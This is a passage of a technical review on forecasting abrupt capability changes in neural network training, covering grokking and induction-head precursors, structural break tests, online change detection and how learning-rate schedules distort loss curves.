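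The same eight runs also show that results from only a few seeds could mislead. A slow-moving average of the gradient, another proposed signal, gave about 2,000 steps of warning in three of the runs, twice as much as ILDR. In the other five, the signal came after grokking, by up to 6,500 steps. The overall size of the parameters changed after grokking in every run, by 450 steps on average.

There is better experimental evidence that a fall in spectral entropy is a step towards grokking. When Truong and colleagues artificially mixed the representations so that entropy could not fall, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. When they also kept the size of the parameters on its normal course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps. However, entropy also fell in the simpler networks, which did not grok, so using it as a warning would have produced false alarms. The threshold also changes with the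 task, from 0.609 for modular arithmetic to 0.655 for combining permutations. A formula for the remaining time gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% range of 6,000 steps either way, so an average forecast would place grokking between roughly 6,000 and 18,000 steps away.

The curvature signal gives the longest warnings relative to the length of training, but it is hard to tell from them when the break will come. For SCAN, Xu fitted the lead time as 0.149·t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. A run that groks at step 1,700 should then have a lead of about 970 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked at about step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of almost 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run itself, so the formula fails there. In the slow runs, the alarm came within the first tenth of training. The wait after an alarm could therefore be about 1,000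 steps or more than 100,000, depending on the learning rate.

Cascade dimension is even less suited to live monitoring, because calculating it requires several networks of different widths. Its clearest feature, a crossing of D = 1, occurs at the transition itself and is visible only after Wang aligns the runs by the epoch at which each one grokked. The companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), also reports a crossing at the transition, on a task with only four examples. That task has no separate test set, so the transition there is abrupt learning without the delay that defines grokking.

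Signals that lead grokking in nearly every run are hard to explain if grokking is purely a noise-driven escape, because a network in an unchanging valley of the loss should show no steady progress. Either grokking on these tasks includes a gradual change, or the measures detect an escape that has already begun but has not yet affected test accuracy. The published leads don't show which explanation is right.

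### Howe's test of a forecasting rule

Howe tried to predict when two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language start copying. Howe went further than the studies above by publishing rules and predictions before running the tests, and by including runs in which copying could not start. Copying counts as having started when repetition improves the network's predictions by at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. The alarm goes off when a previous-token head in the first layer reaches a score of 0.10.

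In the 30 runs from the first section, which differed only in seed, the jump in copying began between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This alarm went off a median of 975 steps before the jump, compared with 50 for the loss rule. Howe used half the seeds to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the jump fell inside it in all 15 of the other runs. The networks' copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump, so it didn't help with forecasting.

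Howe then ran two blind tests, with the window fixed beforehand at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. The blocked runs gave no alarms. In some, Howe had removed all repetition from the text, leaving nothing to copy. In others, the network had only one layer, too few for an induction head.

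Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In the original language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. In the new "trap" language, the next token also depended on the token before the current one. The head was therefore useful even in a network that could never learn to copy, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs.

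The fix was to require both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither sign is reliable alone, since the improvement in copying also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs that did learn to copy. Together they gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In the trap language, the combined rule ranked the ten event times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe specified this combination before the test, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been chosen afterwards to fit the failures.

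The fixed window failed next, because halving the learning rate stretched the gap between alarm and event by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size stretched it by 2.35. But the alarm still came at about the same fraction of the way to the event, with a median of 0.843 and a full range of 0.739 to 0.898 over 80 runs. The new forecast therefore put the event at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, most likely at 1.19 times. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the event fell inside the forecast range in all 5 runs.

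The new range is much safer than the fixed window but much less precise, at 1,250 steps wide in this example instead of 300. Five successes are limited evidence, because a method that was right only 60% of the time would get five out of five about 8% of the time. The 80 runs also mix two alarms, because the runs in the trap language use the combined rule. Howe has no tested explanation for the fraction and warns that it may differ for other networks or abilities.

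Howe had earlier tried to forecast grokking on 466 runs, and many of the attempts failed. One rule combined several measures and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, but it failed when Howe changed the training so that the size of the parameters no longer tracked progress. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction. In one set of arithmetic runs, some networks had developed the right internal structure but could not generalise, and no rule could keep false alarms at or below 5%.

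This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its forecasting rule covers one ability in very small networks, with a mechanism that researchers already understood. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent body. In public checkpoints of larger models from three families (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2), the previous-token head also appeared before copying, which offers some support. But the five Pythia series all began copying after the same number of tokens, so they can't be used to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

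### Forecasts from the training configuration alone

That common date suggests a forecast that needs no signal from inside the run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on the batch size B (the number of sequences in each step) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). Their equation for the number of training steps is

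U = T / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where T is about 574,000. With batches of 16 sequences and 1,024 tokens per sequence, induction heads should start to form after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size brings the date forward by 23% in steps but puts it back by 55% in tokens, because each step now covers twice as much text. The number of parameters made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion.

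The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and induction heads formed at similar token counts across three seeds in each of six configurations. But when configurations vary this widely, the correlation can be high even if individual predictions have sizeable errors. The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the equation predicts that induction heads form at about 820 million tokens. Howe found almost no sign of induction heads in these models at 1.07 billion tokens and clear copying at the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion. The heads therefore formed at between 1.3 and 2.6 times the predicted token count.

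Aoyama and colleagues also identified conditions under which the heads don't form. With 16 tokens or fewer in each sequence, none appeared within a billion training tokens. In further experiments, the heads' formation depended on how often pairs of tokens recurred and how reliably the first token of a pair predicted the second. A developer could use such results to judge in advance whether to expect the heads to form, and to doubt an alarm if the training text makes that unlikely.

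The equation predicts the same step for every run with the same configuration, so it can't explain why copying began at step 5,650 in one of Howe's runs and at step 7,400 in another. The precursor narrowed that 1,750-step spread to a 300-step window. The equation's forecast is less precise but may well be more useful for planning, because it is available while the developer can still change the whole run. Researchers could fit the equation only because they had already watched induction heads form in many models, so they can't do the same for an ability that has not yet appeared.

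### What a warning requires

A precursor must be something the network needs before the event, and finding one usually requires understanding how the ability works. Researchers knew about the previous-token head because they had analyzed the induction circuit. For most abilities that would worry a developer, no one has identified an equivalent. General measures don't require this understanding, but they make it harder to know what caused an alarm. One that Howe tried on grokking appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then raised false alarms in new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of grokking.

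Developers can measure false alarms only in runs without the event. They can create these blocked runs by removing the data that an ability depends on, or by using a network that can't support it. As the trap language showed, they should include runs in which the precursor is useful for something else. The correctly combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. A company training a frontier model normally has one full-sized run and no blocked version of it, so it would have to measure the false alarm rate on smaller models and assume that the rate carries over.

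Researchers also have to set the threshold, the forecast window and the definition of the event before the test runs begin, or they can adjust them until the lead looks impressive. Howe originally defined an event as reaching half of a run's maximum, but had to abandon this after a late outlier changed the maximum and therefore the date of the event. Even a rule set in advance can become inaccurate when the training method changes. The 975-step offset was correct until the learning rate changed, and only runs at other learning rates revealed the problem. A developer who changes the learning rate halfway through a single large run would have no comparable runs for recalibrating the alarm.

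## What can structural break tests detect near the end of a sample?

A structural break test uses only the series itself, so an analyst can apply one to a curve even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it. Economists developed these tests to find changes in past data, and most of them work best with many observations on both sides of the change. Someone watching a scaling curve for a new break usually has many observations from before the break and only a few from after it.

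### Testing a single date

Sometimes the analyst has a particular date in mind, such as the step at which a developer changed the learning rate. The Chow test fits one line to the whole series and then fits separate lines before and after that date. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the comparison as

F = [(SSR_all − SSR_split) / k] / [SSR_split / (T − 2k)]

SSR_all is the sum of squared residuals (the vertical distances from the points to the line) for the single line, and SSR_split is the total for the two lines. T is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, here two (an intercept and a slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst needs to know whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce.

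Suppose fitting one line to 40 points gives an SSR of 0.50, and fitting two lines gives 0.36. Then F = (0.14/2)/(0.36/36) = 7.0. The critical value for a 5% test, which F exceeds in only 5% of series without a break, is about 3.3, so the test signals a break.

That critical value is correct only if the break date was chosen without looking at the series. An analyst who plots the curve, sees a bend at point 25 and then tests point 25 has already searched all the dates by eye.

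### Searching for an unknown date

Quandt proposed in 1960 to calculate the statistic at every permitted date and keep the largest value. Andrews gave the general theory of such tests in 1993, according to Casini and Perron's 2018 review, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. The largest of many noisy values tends to be higher than the value at one date chosen in advance, so the test needs a higher critical value.

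Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, recalculated the critical values from 100,000 simulations. The table shows the values for a 5% test of one coefficient. The statistic here is approximately the square of the ratio of the estimated change to its standard error, so the last column gives the size of change the test requires.

| Dates searched | Critical value | Change required, in standard errors |
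|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 3.79 | 1.95 |
| Middle 40% of the sample | 7.47 | 2.73 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 3.12 |

An analyst who searched the middle 70% of the sample for a break but used the critical value for testing a single date would raise far too many false alarms. Even a threshold of 7.12 would give a false alarm in one out of ten series without a break. These values assume stationary explanatory variables. A test for a kink in a trend needs its own table, but searching raises the threshold for that test too.

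Searching the middle 70% means trimming (excluding) 15% of the dates at each end. A date too close to either end leaves too few observations to estimate the coefficients on that side, according to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs this search. Andrews recommended 15% for researchers who have no better information. Trimming less also raises the critical value (last row of the table), which makes breaks in the middle harder to detect.

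With 40 points and 15% trimming, the last six points cannot be break dates. If the slope changed after point 36, the search can only place the break at point 34 or earlier, so the segment after the estimated break mixes points from before and after the actual change. The restriction is tighter with only eight models, because fitting a separate line after the break requires at least two of them, a quarter of the sample. A line through two points fits them exactly, so the fit can't show how noisy they are.

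Some tests include dates near the ends, but Casini and Perron warn that they usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size. In *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (2012), McCracken shows that Chow tests and related predictive tests can be consistent for a change at either end, meaning their probability of detecting the change approaches 100% as the sample grows. However, his result covers changes in the intercept of a linear regression. A break in a scaling curve changes the slope, so the first few points after it lie only slightly off the old line.

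### Several breaks

A test for one break can fail to detect any break in a series that has two. If the slope steepens and later returns to its old value, the first and last segments look alike, and no single split separates the steeper segment from both of them. The method of Bai and Perron, which Casini and Perron review, allows for several breaks. It fits a separate line to each segment and chooses the break dates that minimise the total sum of squared residuals (SSR).

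Checking every combination of break dates quickly becomes slow, since 40 points allow 575,757 ways to place five breaks. But those combinations reuse the same segments, of which there are at most 40 × 41/2 = 820, so the program calculates the SSR of each segment only once. It then finds the best way to divide the first 10 points, the first 11 and so on into two segments, and uses those results to find the best division into three. With 15% trimming, every segment must have at least six points, so a series of 40 can have no more than five breaks.

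Casini and Perron recommend choosing the number of breaks by starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. If that test detects a break, the analyst can test whether adding another would improve the fit enough, and repeat this until it doesn't. Skipping the first test and starting the second from zero breaks can make it stop too early. They also report Yang's finding that estimating breaks one at a time, starting with the most prominent, gives reliable dates in many models but not for changes in the slope of a linear trend. For scaling curves, the analyst should therefore estimate the dates together.

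The method gives an uncertain date even when the break is real. Casini and Perron note that the most common confidence intervals for the break date are too narrow when the break is small. One alternative includes the true date about as often as it should, but its intervals can cover the entire sample. Casini and Perron describe all these methods as retrospective, and trimming makes the methods poorly suited to a break that began a few observations ago.

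### Tests designed for the last few observations

*End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) covers the case where the period of possible change contains very few observations, perhaps only one. Chow had already proposed a test for this case, which compares the new points with a line fitted to the old ones. Andrews points out that Chow's test is valid only if the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and if the explanatory variables are unrelated to the errors. A long record before the break does not remove these requirements, because the result depends on the few errors at the end, whereas most tests average the errors of many observations, and that average is approximately normal.

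Suppose that one observation in ten has five times the standard deviation of the others. An analyst measures the overall standard deviation correctly, assumes a normal distribution and sets a threshold for a single new point that should give a false alarm 0.1% of the time. The true rate would be about 1.3%, thirteen times the intended rate.

Andrews avoids assuming normality by calculating the critical value from the earlier data. In outline, the analyst fits the old trend and calculates a statistic from the last m residuals, then calculates the same statistic for every block of m consecutive residuals earlier in the series. The test signals a break if the statistic for the last block is larger than about 95% of the earlier ones.

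This comparison allows for unusual error distributions, because occasional large errors also appear in the earlier blocks. It also allows for correlation between neighbouring errors, because each block keeps neighbours together. But the errors must be stationary, or the earlier blocks will not show how the last one would have behaved without a break. Training runs can easily violate this condition, for example if the noise shrinks as the learning rate falls.

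A short record also limits the precision of the critical value. With 40 points and m = 4, the 36 earlier residuals form 33 overlapping blocks, so a 5% test requires the last block to exceed all but one of them. A 1% test would need at least 100 blocks for a sensible threshold. Because the blocks overlap, they contain only as much information as nine separate ones.

Extrapolating the fitted trend adds error on top of the noise, and this error grows with distance from the earlier data. If the noise is independent, the typical prediction error four steps ahead is about 7% larger than the noise with 36 earlier points and 57% larger with eight. Earlier residuals come from points inside the fitted range, so they don't include this extra error. Comparing new prediction errors directly with those residuals would raise too many false alarms in a short series.

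*End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) adapts the approach to economic relationships that fail suddenly. The series involved wander individually but normally stay close to a fixed relationship with each other. The paper applies the approach to the link between interest rates and exchange rates during the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series*, used it to look for price bubbles that are still under way. In their model, the price follows a random walk when there is no bubble, so its changes from one period to the next are noise around zero. During a bubble, the changes tend to grow. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, gives one of their statistics as

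S = 1·Δy_1 + 2·Δy_2 + … + m·Δy_m

where Δy_j is the jth change in the final block. Later changes count for more because a growing bubble affects them more. According to Skrobotov, Astill and colleagues recommend m = 10 on the basis of simulations. Their tests outperform a standard recursive search when the bubble is short and at the end of the sample. A few short bubbles earlier in the record do no lasting damage to the critical values in a long enough sample.

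### Detecting a change without identifying it

The same weighted sum works for a scaling curve if residuals from the old trend replace the price changes. Suppose m = 4 and the slope changes by 0.05 per point, so the residuals have expected values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The expected weighted sum is then 0.05 × (1 + 4 + 9 + 16) = 1.5. It is also 1.5 for a lasting jump of 0.15 with no change in slope, since 0.15 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 1.5, and for a single spike of 0.375 at the last point, since 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. If the noise is the same, the test is equally likely to signal a break in all three cases, although only the first is a break in the sense used here.

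Fitting a new line to the four points does not help much. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the old line is known. If the new line is also known to start where the old one ends, the standard error of the change in slope is 0.018, so a change of 0.05 is almost three standard errors. If the line may also have jumped at the break, the standard error rises to 0.045, nearly as large as the change. An end-of-sample test can therefore detect a departure from the old trend before there are enough points to estimate the new one precisely.

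Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic*, studies the problem using a forecasting model's errors. Many existing tests compare the average loss during a forecast period with the average loss before it, so they can miss a short failure. Suppose 20 forecast errors follow 20 earlier ones, and the last four are too high by two standard deviations of the noise. The average error over the forecast period then rises by 0.4 standard deviations, which is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference between the two averages. Comparing the last four errors with the four before them gives a difference of 2.8 standard errors.

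Casini's test finds the largest deviation among short blocks and compares it with a critical value adjusted for that search. He reports large gains in power when the failure is brief or near the end of the sample. His theory relies on increasingly frequent observations over a fixed period, so the test suits a densely logged training curve better than a comparison of eight models.

### How many points does a change of slope require?

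We can calculate the shortest possible delay from a favourable case. Suppose the analyst knows the old line exactly, knows when the slope may have changed and tests for a change in one direction. The noise is independent from point to point and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If the slope changes by δ per point, the residual at the jth new point has mean δj.

The best statistic is again the sum of the residuals weighted by j. Without a break, its average is zero and its standard deviation is σ·√(Σj²), where the sum runs from 1 to m. With a break, its average is δ·Σj². The signal-to-noise ratio is the second average divided by the standard deviation, and its square is

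δ²·Σj² / σ² ≈ δ²·m³ / (3σ²)

Σj² equals m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6, which is approximately m³/3 for large m. The information grows with the cube of m because each new point adds to the sample and also lies further from the old line than the one before.

A one-sided 5% test signals a break when the weighted sum exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. For 80% power, the signal-to-noise ratio must be 0.842 higher, or about 2.49, so its square must be about 6.2. With δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, Σj² must be at least 24.7. The sum is 14 for three points and 30 for four, so four points are enough. Halving δ raises the requirement to 98.9, which takes seven points.

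| Points after the break | Power with δ = 0.05 | Power with δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 24% |
| 4 | 86% | 39% |
| 5 | 98% | 58% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 7 | almost 100% | 91% |

The first new point is nearly useless for detecting a break, since a test at the 5% level signals a break 5% of the time even when there is none. A delay of four points may be only a few hundred steps on a training curve, but it is a ten-thousandfold increase in scale when each point is a model ten times larger than the last.

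In practice, the analyst has to estimate the old line and usually doesn't know the date of the break. The next table shows how many new points are needed in each case, still with σ known. When the line is unknown, the calculation estimates it from 20 points before the break. When the date is unknown, the break could have come at any of the last 15 possible dates, so the calculation divides the 5% false alarm rate equally among them. This raises the threshold for each date from 1.645 to about 2.71 standard deviations. This threshold is slightly stricter than necessary, because tests at neighbouring dates use much of the same data.

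| What the analyst knows | Points needed, δ = 0.05 | Points needed, δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line and date | 4 | 7 |
| Date only | 5 | 10 |
| Old line only | 5 | 8 |
| Neither | 7 | 15 |

Detection takes longer when there are fewer points before the break. With eight earlier points instead of 20, detecting the larger change takes about nine new points, even if the analyst knows the date of the break. A forecaster comparing a handful of large models can't expect to have that many.

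Repeating runs often takes less compute than extending the curve for the same gain in power. Training four models with different seeds at each size and averaging their results halves σ, if seed variation is the main source of noise. This has the same effect as doubling δ, so it reduces the delay for the smaller change from seven sizes to four in the favourable case. If each size needs ten times the compute of the last, four seeds at four sizes use about 1/250 of the compute of one seed at seven sizes.

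### Monitoring a series as it grows

All these calculations assume a single test at a fixed time. A developer monitoring a training run will want to retest as new observations arrive, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the developer applies a 5% test to 20 separate blocks of data, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Testing the accumulating series after each observation raises this chance more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data, but with an ordinary fixed threshold the chance still approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

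Chu, Stinchcombe and White's 1996 solution was a boundary that widens over time. They chose its shape so that, if there is no break, the chance of the test statistic ever crossing it stays at, say, 5%, however long monitoring lasts. If a break comes long after monitoring begins, the statistic has to cross a wider boundary, so detection usually takes longer. Bubble monitoring requires a similar precaution. One method that Skrobotov reviews dates the start of a bubble to the first time a recursive statistic exceeds its critical value. To prevent false detections, the method's significance level must fall towards zero as the sample grows.

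The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is an older and simpler monitor. One version, for upward changes, is

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + e_t/σ − 0.5)

where e_t is the latest residual from the old trend. Subtracting 0.5 at each step pulls C back towards zero when there is only noise. After a lasting upward change, the residuals outweigh the subtraction and C rises until it passes a limit h, which triggers the alarm.

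With h = 4 and independent normal noise, the test gives a false alarm about every 340 observations on average and detects a lasting jump of one standard deviation after an average of about 8.4 observations. Raising h to 5 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, at about one every 930 observations, but increases the average delay to 10.4. For the slope change of δ = 0.05 with σ = 0.1, and ignoring noise, C would be 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5 and 7.5 after the first six new points. It would pass h = 4 at the fifth point and h = 5 at the sixth.

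Bayesian online changepoint detection keeps a probability for every possible time since the last break, instead of using a limit. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the times under which that observation was more likely and lowers the others. It also needs a hazard rate, the prior probability of a break at each step.

A simplified version considers only one possible break date and assumes that the analyst knows the new slope. With δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the first four points after a break typically multiply the odds in favour of it by about 43, and the first five by about 970. If the hazard rate is 1 in 100, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the odds are still against a break after four points but almost 10 to 1 in favour after five. If the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds are about even after five points and 87 to 1 in favour after six. A lower hazard rate prevents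 some false alarms but delays detection, as does a higher limit in the CUSUM.

The method also gives a probability of a break at the next step, but this is just the hazard rate. If the rate is constant at 1 in 100, the forecast remains 1 in 100 whether the curve has been steady for ten steps or a thousand. An analyst could estimate the rate from earlier curves, but the forecast would then be based on those curves.

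### Detecting events that come faster and faster

Progress is sometimes recorded as dates of events rather than points on a curve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how many events an observer needs to distinguish a steady rate from an accelerating one. It models an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Each event in the model is one improvement. Under steady progress, improvements arrive at random with a constant average rate, while under acceleration each improvement multiplies the rate by e^ℓ.

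If the observer accepts an error rate of α in both directions, the number of events needed when ℓ is small is approximately

n = (12·z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for α = 5%, which makes the first factor about 3.19. With ℓ = 0.1, each event raises the rate by about 10.5%, and the formula gives about 15 events. By then the rate has more than quadrupled. In the cases that Li and colleagues calculated exactly, the number needed was one or two higher than the formula gives.

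The formula is identical to the approximation for a change of slope with σ = 1, δ = ℓ and 95% power instead of 80%. The evidence again grows with the cube of the number of observations, because the logarithm of the arrival rate rises by ℓ per event.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. The observer knows the initial rate and ℓ, sees every event, and decides once, after a fixed number of events. Any acceleration begins with the first event. If the initial rate is unknown, they estimate that the observer needs about 1.59 times as many events, or roughly 24 for ℓ = 0.1, but they have not proved this. They also warn against using the result for an alarm checked after every event, or for acceleration that starts at an unknown time. If ℓ is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of events is enough for every case.

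In the model, the delay can use up most of the time available for a response. With constants chosen for illustration, progress would accelerate without limit after about 17 to 25 months on average, depending on the size of each improvement. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about 10. If each one doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but these take an average of 17.3 months and leave an average of 1.7. These results are not forecasts of real AI progress, but they show why a small number of required events does not guarantee an early warning.

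### Breaks that have not yet left a trace

When the sample contains no sign of a coming break, a test's power to detect that break equals its false alarm rate. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, applied to 100 curves that were about to break and 100 that weren't, would flag about five curves in each group. A more sophisticated statistic or a larger sample of the same kind could not change this.

A smooth break does change the loss before the break, and a test's power depends on the size of that change. In the earlier example, where the break increases the exponent by 0.5 and has sharpness f = 0.2, the loss halfway to the break was 0.31% below the old line. Suppose the analyst knows the old line exactly and tests one measurement there, with 1% noise. A one-sided 5% test would detect the break about 9% of the time. A tenth of the way to the break, where the loss is lower by only one part in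 a million, the power would be 5.001%.

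## Where do trained networks violate the assumption of stationarity?

In a training run, the learning rate, the noise and sometimes the data all change while the network keeps learning normally. When researchers compare models at different scales, they also tune each model separately. A structural break test can therefore detect a real change without showing that the network responds differently to training or scale.

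### What the tests assume

Most of these tests start from the equation

y_t = a + b·x_t + u_t

For a scaling curve, y_t is usually the logarithm of the loss, x_t is the logarithm of the steps, data or model size, and u_t is the error. The test's null hypothesis is that a and b are the same for every observation. The loss can fall along the line, so only the errors need to be stationary.

The errors must have a mean of zero and constant variance. Neighbouring errors may be correlated, but the correlation must depend only on how far apart they are, and it must fade fast enough that distant stretches of the series are nearly independent. Each y_t must also measure the same quantity in the same way, on a system that would follow the same line if there were no break.

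A test relies on all of these conditions. If the variance doubles halfway through, or one model has a badly chosen learning rate, the test may reject the null hypothesis even though a and b never changed.

### How the learning rate bends a loss curve

Developers rarely keep the learning rate constant throughout training. They raise it during warm-up and later lower it, which they call annealing or decay. One common schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it over the last 10% to 20% of steps. The loss starts to fall faster when the decay begins.

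Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, propose a formula for the whole curve:

L(s) = L0 + A·S1^(−α) − C·S2

S1 is the sum of the learning rates up to step s, and the first two terms are an ordinary power law with a floor. S2 measures how much the learning rate has fallen. If η_i is the learning rate at step i, then

m_i = λ·m_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

and S2 is the sum of all the m_i so far. With λ = 0.999, each cut goes on lowering the loss for roughly 1,000 steps. Tissue and colleagues added this memory because the loss in their experiments turned some time after the learning rate did.

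For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, they estimated L0 = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. The table uses these constants to compare two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant learning rate and one whose learning rate falls linearly to zero starting at step 16,000.

| Step | Loss at a constant learning rate | Loss with decay from step 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
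| 16,000 | 2.854 | 2.854 |
| 17,000 | 2.847 | 2.840 |
| 18,000 | 2.840 | 2.820 |
| 19,000 | 2.834 | 2.799 |
| 20,000 | 2.828 | 2.778 |

Between steps 17,000 and 18,000, the loss falls about three times as fast with decay as without it. By step 18,000 the gap is 0.020, about seven times the standard deviation between seeds that *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports for a small model. An end-of-sample test would easily detect it. The slope stays changed until the run ends, so this is a break on these axes, but the developer chose when it would happen.

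Tissue and colleagues picture the loss surface as a slide with curved sides. Training moves the network down the slide while it swings from side to side. A smaller learning rate reduces the swing, which lowers the loss without requiring any new ability. The loss rises again when the learning rate does, as happened repeatedly in their test of a cyclic schedule, which suggests that the earlier drop did not come from a lasting new skill.

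The formula, fitted to two runs of 20,000 steps, predicted the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under schedules not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 at a loss of 2.8. This error is far smaller than the final gap of 0.050 in the table, so the formula can account for most of such a bend before anyone tests for a break.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, keep the power law in S1, with the learning rates of the warm-up added to the sum, but replace the last term with

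B·Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k)·[1 − (C·η_k^(−γ)·S_k + 1)^(−β)]

where S_k is the sum of the learning rates from step k onwards. Each cut again lowers the loss gradually, but its effect approaches its limit as a power law instead of exponentially. The team chose this form after training models for 8,000 steps, cutting the learning rate abruptly and watching what followed. After a cut from 0.0003 to 0.00009, the extra reduction in loss grew to about 0.09 and levelled off, and a power law matched its slow final stage better than an exponential did.

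Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three runs at each of three model sizes, from 25 to 400 million parameters, and tested it on new schedules, including runs three times as long. The mean error was 0.12% to 0.19%, and the largest was 0.40% to 0.70%. A rival they call the Momentum Law, apparently the formula of Tissue and colleagues, had mean errors of 0.14% to 0.25% and a largest error of 1.00%. The gain is small on average but more useful in the worst cases, because a test for breaks is likely to react where the baseline is furthest off.

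### Noise that changes with the learning rate

The learning rate η also changes the errors around the trend. Suppose the loss surface is a valley with curvature a, and x is the network's distance from the bottom. One training step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds η times the gradient noise from using a random batch. This is the model of critical slowing down from the discussion of precursors, with φ = 1 − ηa.

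If the gradient noise has variance σ² and ηa is small, the noise raises the average loss by about ησ²/4. Luo and colleagues obtain the same factor in a theoretical analysis with many such directions. The scatter of this extra loss is proportional to its average, so cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces both about tenfold.

Cutting the learning rate also makes successive errors more alike. With ηa = 0.1, φ is 0.9, and the extra losses at successive steps have a correlation of φ², or 0.81. After a tenfold cut, φ is 0.99 and the correlation is 0.98. One decision by the developer therefore changes the trend, the variance and the dependence between errors at the same time. Someone watching only for rising autocorrelation could mistake this for an approaching tipping point, although the falling variance would be evidence against one.

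The noise between seeds changes too. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained small models with seven seeds each and found that the spread between seeds shrank as the loss fell. For one dataset, they assigned a standard deviation of 0.05 to losses above 7 and 0.002 to losses below 3. For another, they assigned 0.1 at a loss of 6 and 0.01 at a loss of 3.

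Andrews's end-of-sample test takes its critical value from earlier errors. A drop in noise like the first of these would make that value up to 25 times too large, so the test would miss almost any break late in the curve. If the noise grew instead, for example because the developer raised the learning rate, the test would give false alarms.

### How much information do 10,000 losses contain?

A training curve can have thousands of points, which makes it look like ideal material for a statistical test. But dependence reduces the information in them. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is φ, and between errors k steps apart is φ^k, then n errors determine their mean about as precisely as

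n·(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. For n = 10,000 and φ = 0.99, this is 10,000 × 0.01/1.99, or about 50. The next table shows what happens to a 5% test of a mean if the analyst wrongly assumes that the errors are independent.

| Correlation between neighbours | Equivalent number of independent losses | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 526 | 65% |
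| 0.99 | 50 | 89% |

In the last row, the true standard error is 14 times the one the analyst calculates, so an ordinary drift in the errors looks like overwhelming evidence. About the same correction applies to the slope of a long series.

More frequent logging barely helps. If the analyst keeps only every hundredth loss, the remaining 100 points are still worth about 46 independent ones.

The correlation between neighbours can also be misleadingly low. Each training loss usually comes from a new batch, which adds independent noise. Suppose this noise makes up 90% of the variance, and a slow component with a correlation of 0.99 makes up the rest. Neighbouring losses have a correlation of about 0.1, for which the formula gives about 8,200 independent observations. The correct number is about 480, because the slow component persists for hundreds of steps and does not average out.

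Smoothing the curve adds dependence and can create an apparent early warning. To estimate the loss at a step, Porian and colleagues average the training losses within 5% of that step on either side. This works well for their purpose of estimating final losses. But if the slope changed at step 10,000, the smoothed curve would start to bend at about step 9,524, where the averaging window first includes steps after the break. A researcher who tested a precursor on such a curve could credit it with more than 470 steps of lead time that came entirely from later data. Averaging only past losses avoids this problem but lengthens the detection delay.

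### The edge of stability

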